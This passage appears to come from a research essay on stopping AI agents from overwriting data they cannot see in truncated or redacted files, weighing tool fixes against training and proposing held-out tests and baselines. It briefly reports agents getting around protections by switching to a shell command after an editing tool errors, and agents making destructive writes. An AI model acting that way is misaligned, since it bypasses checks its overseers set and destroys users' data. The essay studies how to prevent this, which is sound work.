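The case for fixing tools first is strong, because a program that refuses to delete unseen lines works every time and with every model, while a trained habit works only most of the time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a study by Li (2026) of agents that repeat a write because they don't know whether the first attempt succeeded. Giving each request a unique key, so that the server can recognise a repeat, reduced the rate from 28% to 4% without any training. In *Bench2Robust*, too, notes in the prompt helped more than reinforcement learning.

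But agents often work with tools that their developers don't control, such as another company's connector or an old service that accepts only full replacements. Agents also get around protections, for example by using a shell command after an editing tool returns an error, and a refusal achieves little if the agent responds by trying a riskier method. A tool can refuse a dangerous write, but it can't decide whether the rest of the file is worth reading or explain to the user what is missing.

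A company that controls its agent's tools should fix the tools before it pays for training. Companies that train models to work with thousands of outside tools have more reason to do both. Their training should include some tools that don't block bad writes, since an agent that has practiced only with tools that do may never learn to avoid bad writes itself.

### Tests that would show a general skill

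An agent that does well on new files with familiar notices may only have learned the notices. A convincing test would keep whole categories out of training:

| Kept out of training | Result that would suggest a general skill |
| --- | --- |
| Some wordings of notices | The agent responds to an unfamiliar notice as well as to a familiar one |
| Redaction | After training on truncation alone, the agent avoids saving masks as real values |
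| Customer records and wiki pages | After training on settings files, the agent loses less data in both |
| Some tools and harnesses | The agent chooses the partial update even when the tool has an unfamiliar name |
| Complete files that mention truncation | The agent makes the edit without stopping |

The test should also include pairs of complete and silently truncated files that produce the same view. The agent should save equally often in both cases. If it doesn't, the test contains a clue to which files are truncated, such as a file name or the order of the tasks.

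The trained agent should be compared with two other models. The first is the original model with a warning in its prompt that content may be missing. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, a similar warning raised detection from 28.0% to 81.5%, and their training reached 88.0%. Without this comparison, an improvement that a one-sentence warning could mostly achieve might be attributed to training. The second is a model trained on the same tasks with a reward that checks only the requested change, which would separate the effect of the reward from that of extra practice.

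Each kind of training should be repeated with several random seeds. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so part of the gain they measured could be luck. The results should also report destructive writes and completed edits separately for each category of incomplete view, because an agent that handles truncation well could have a good average even if it still saves asterisks as passwords.
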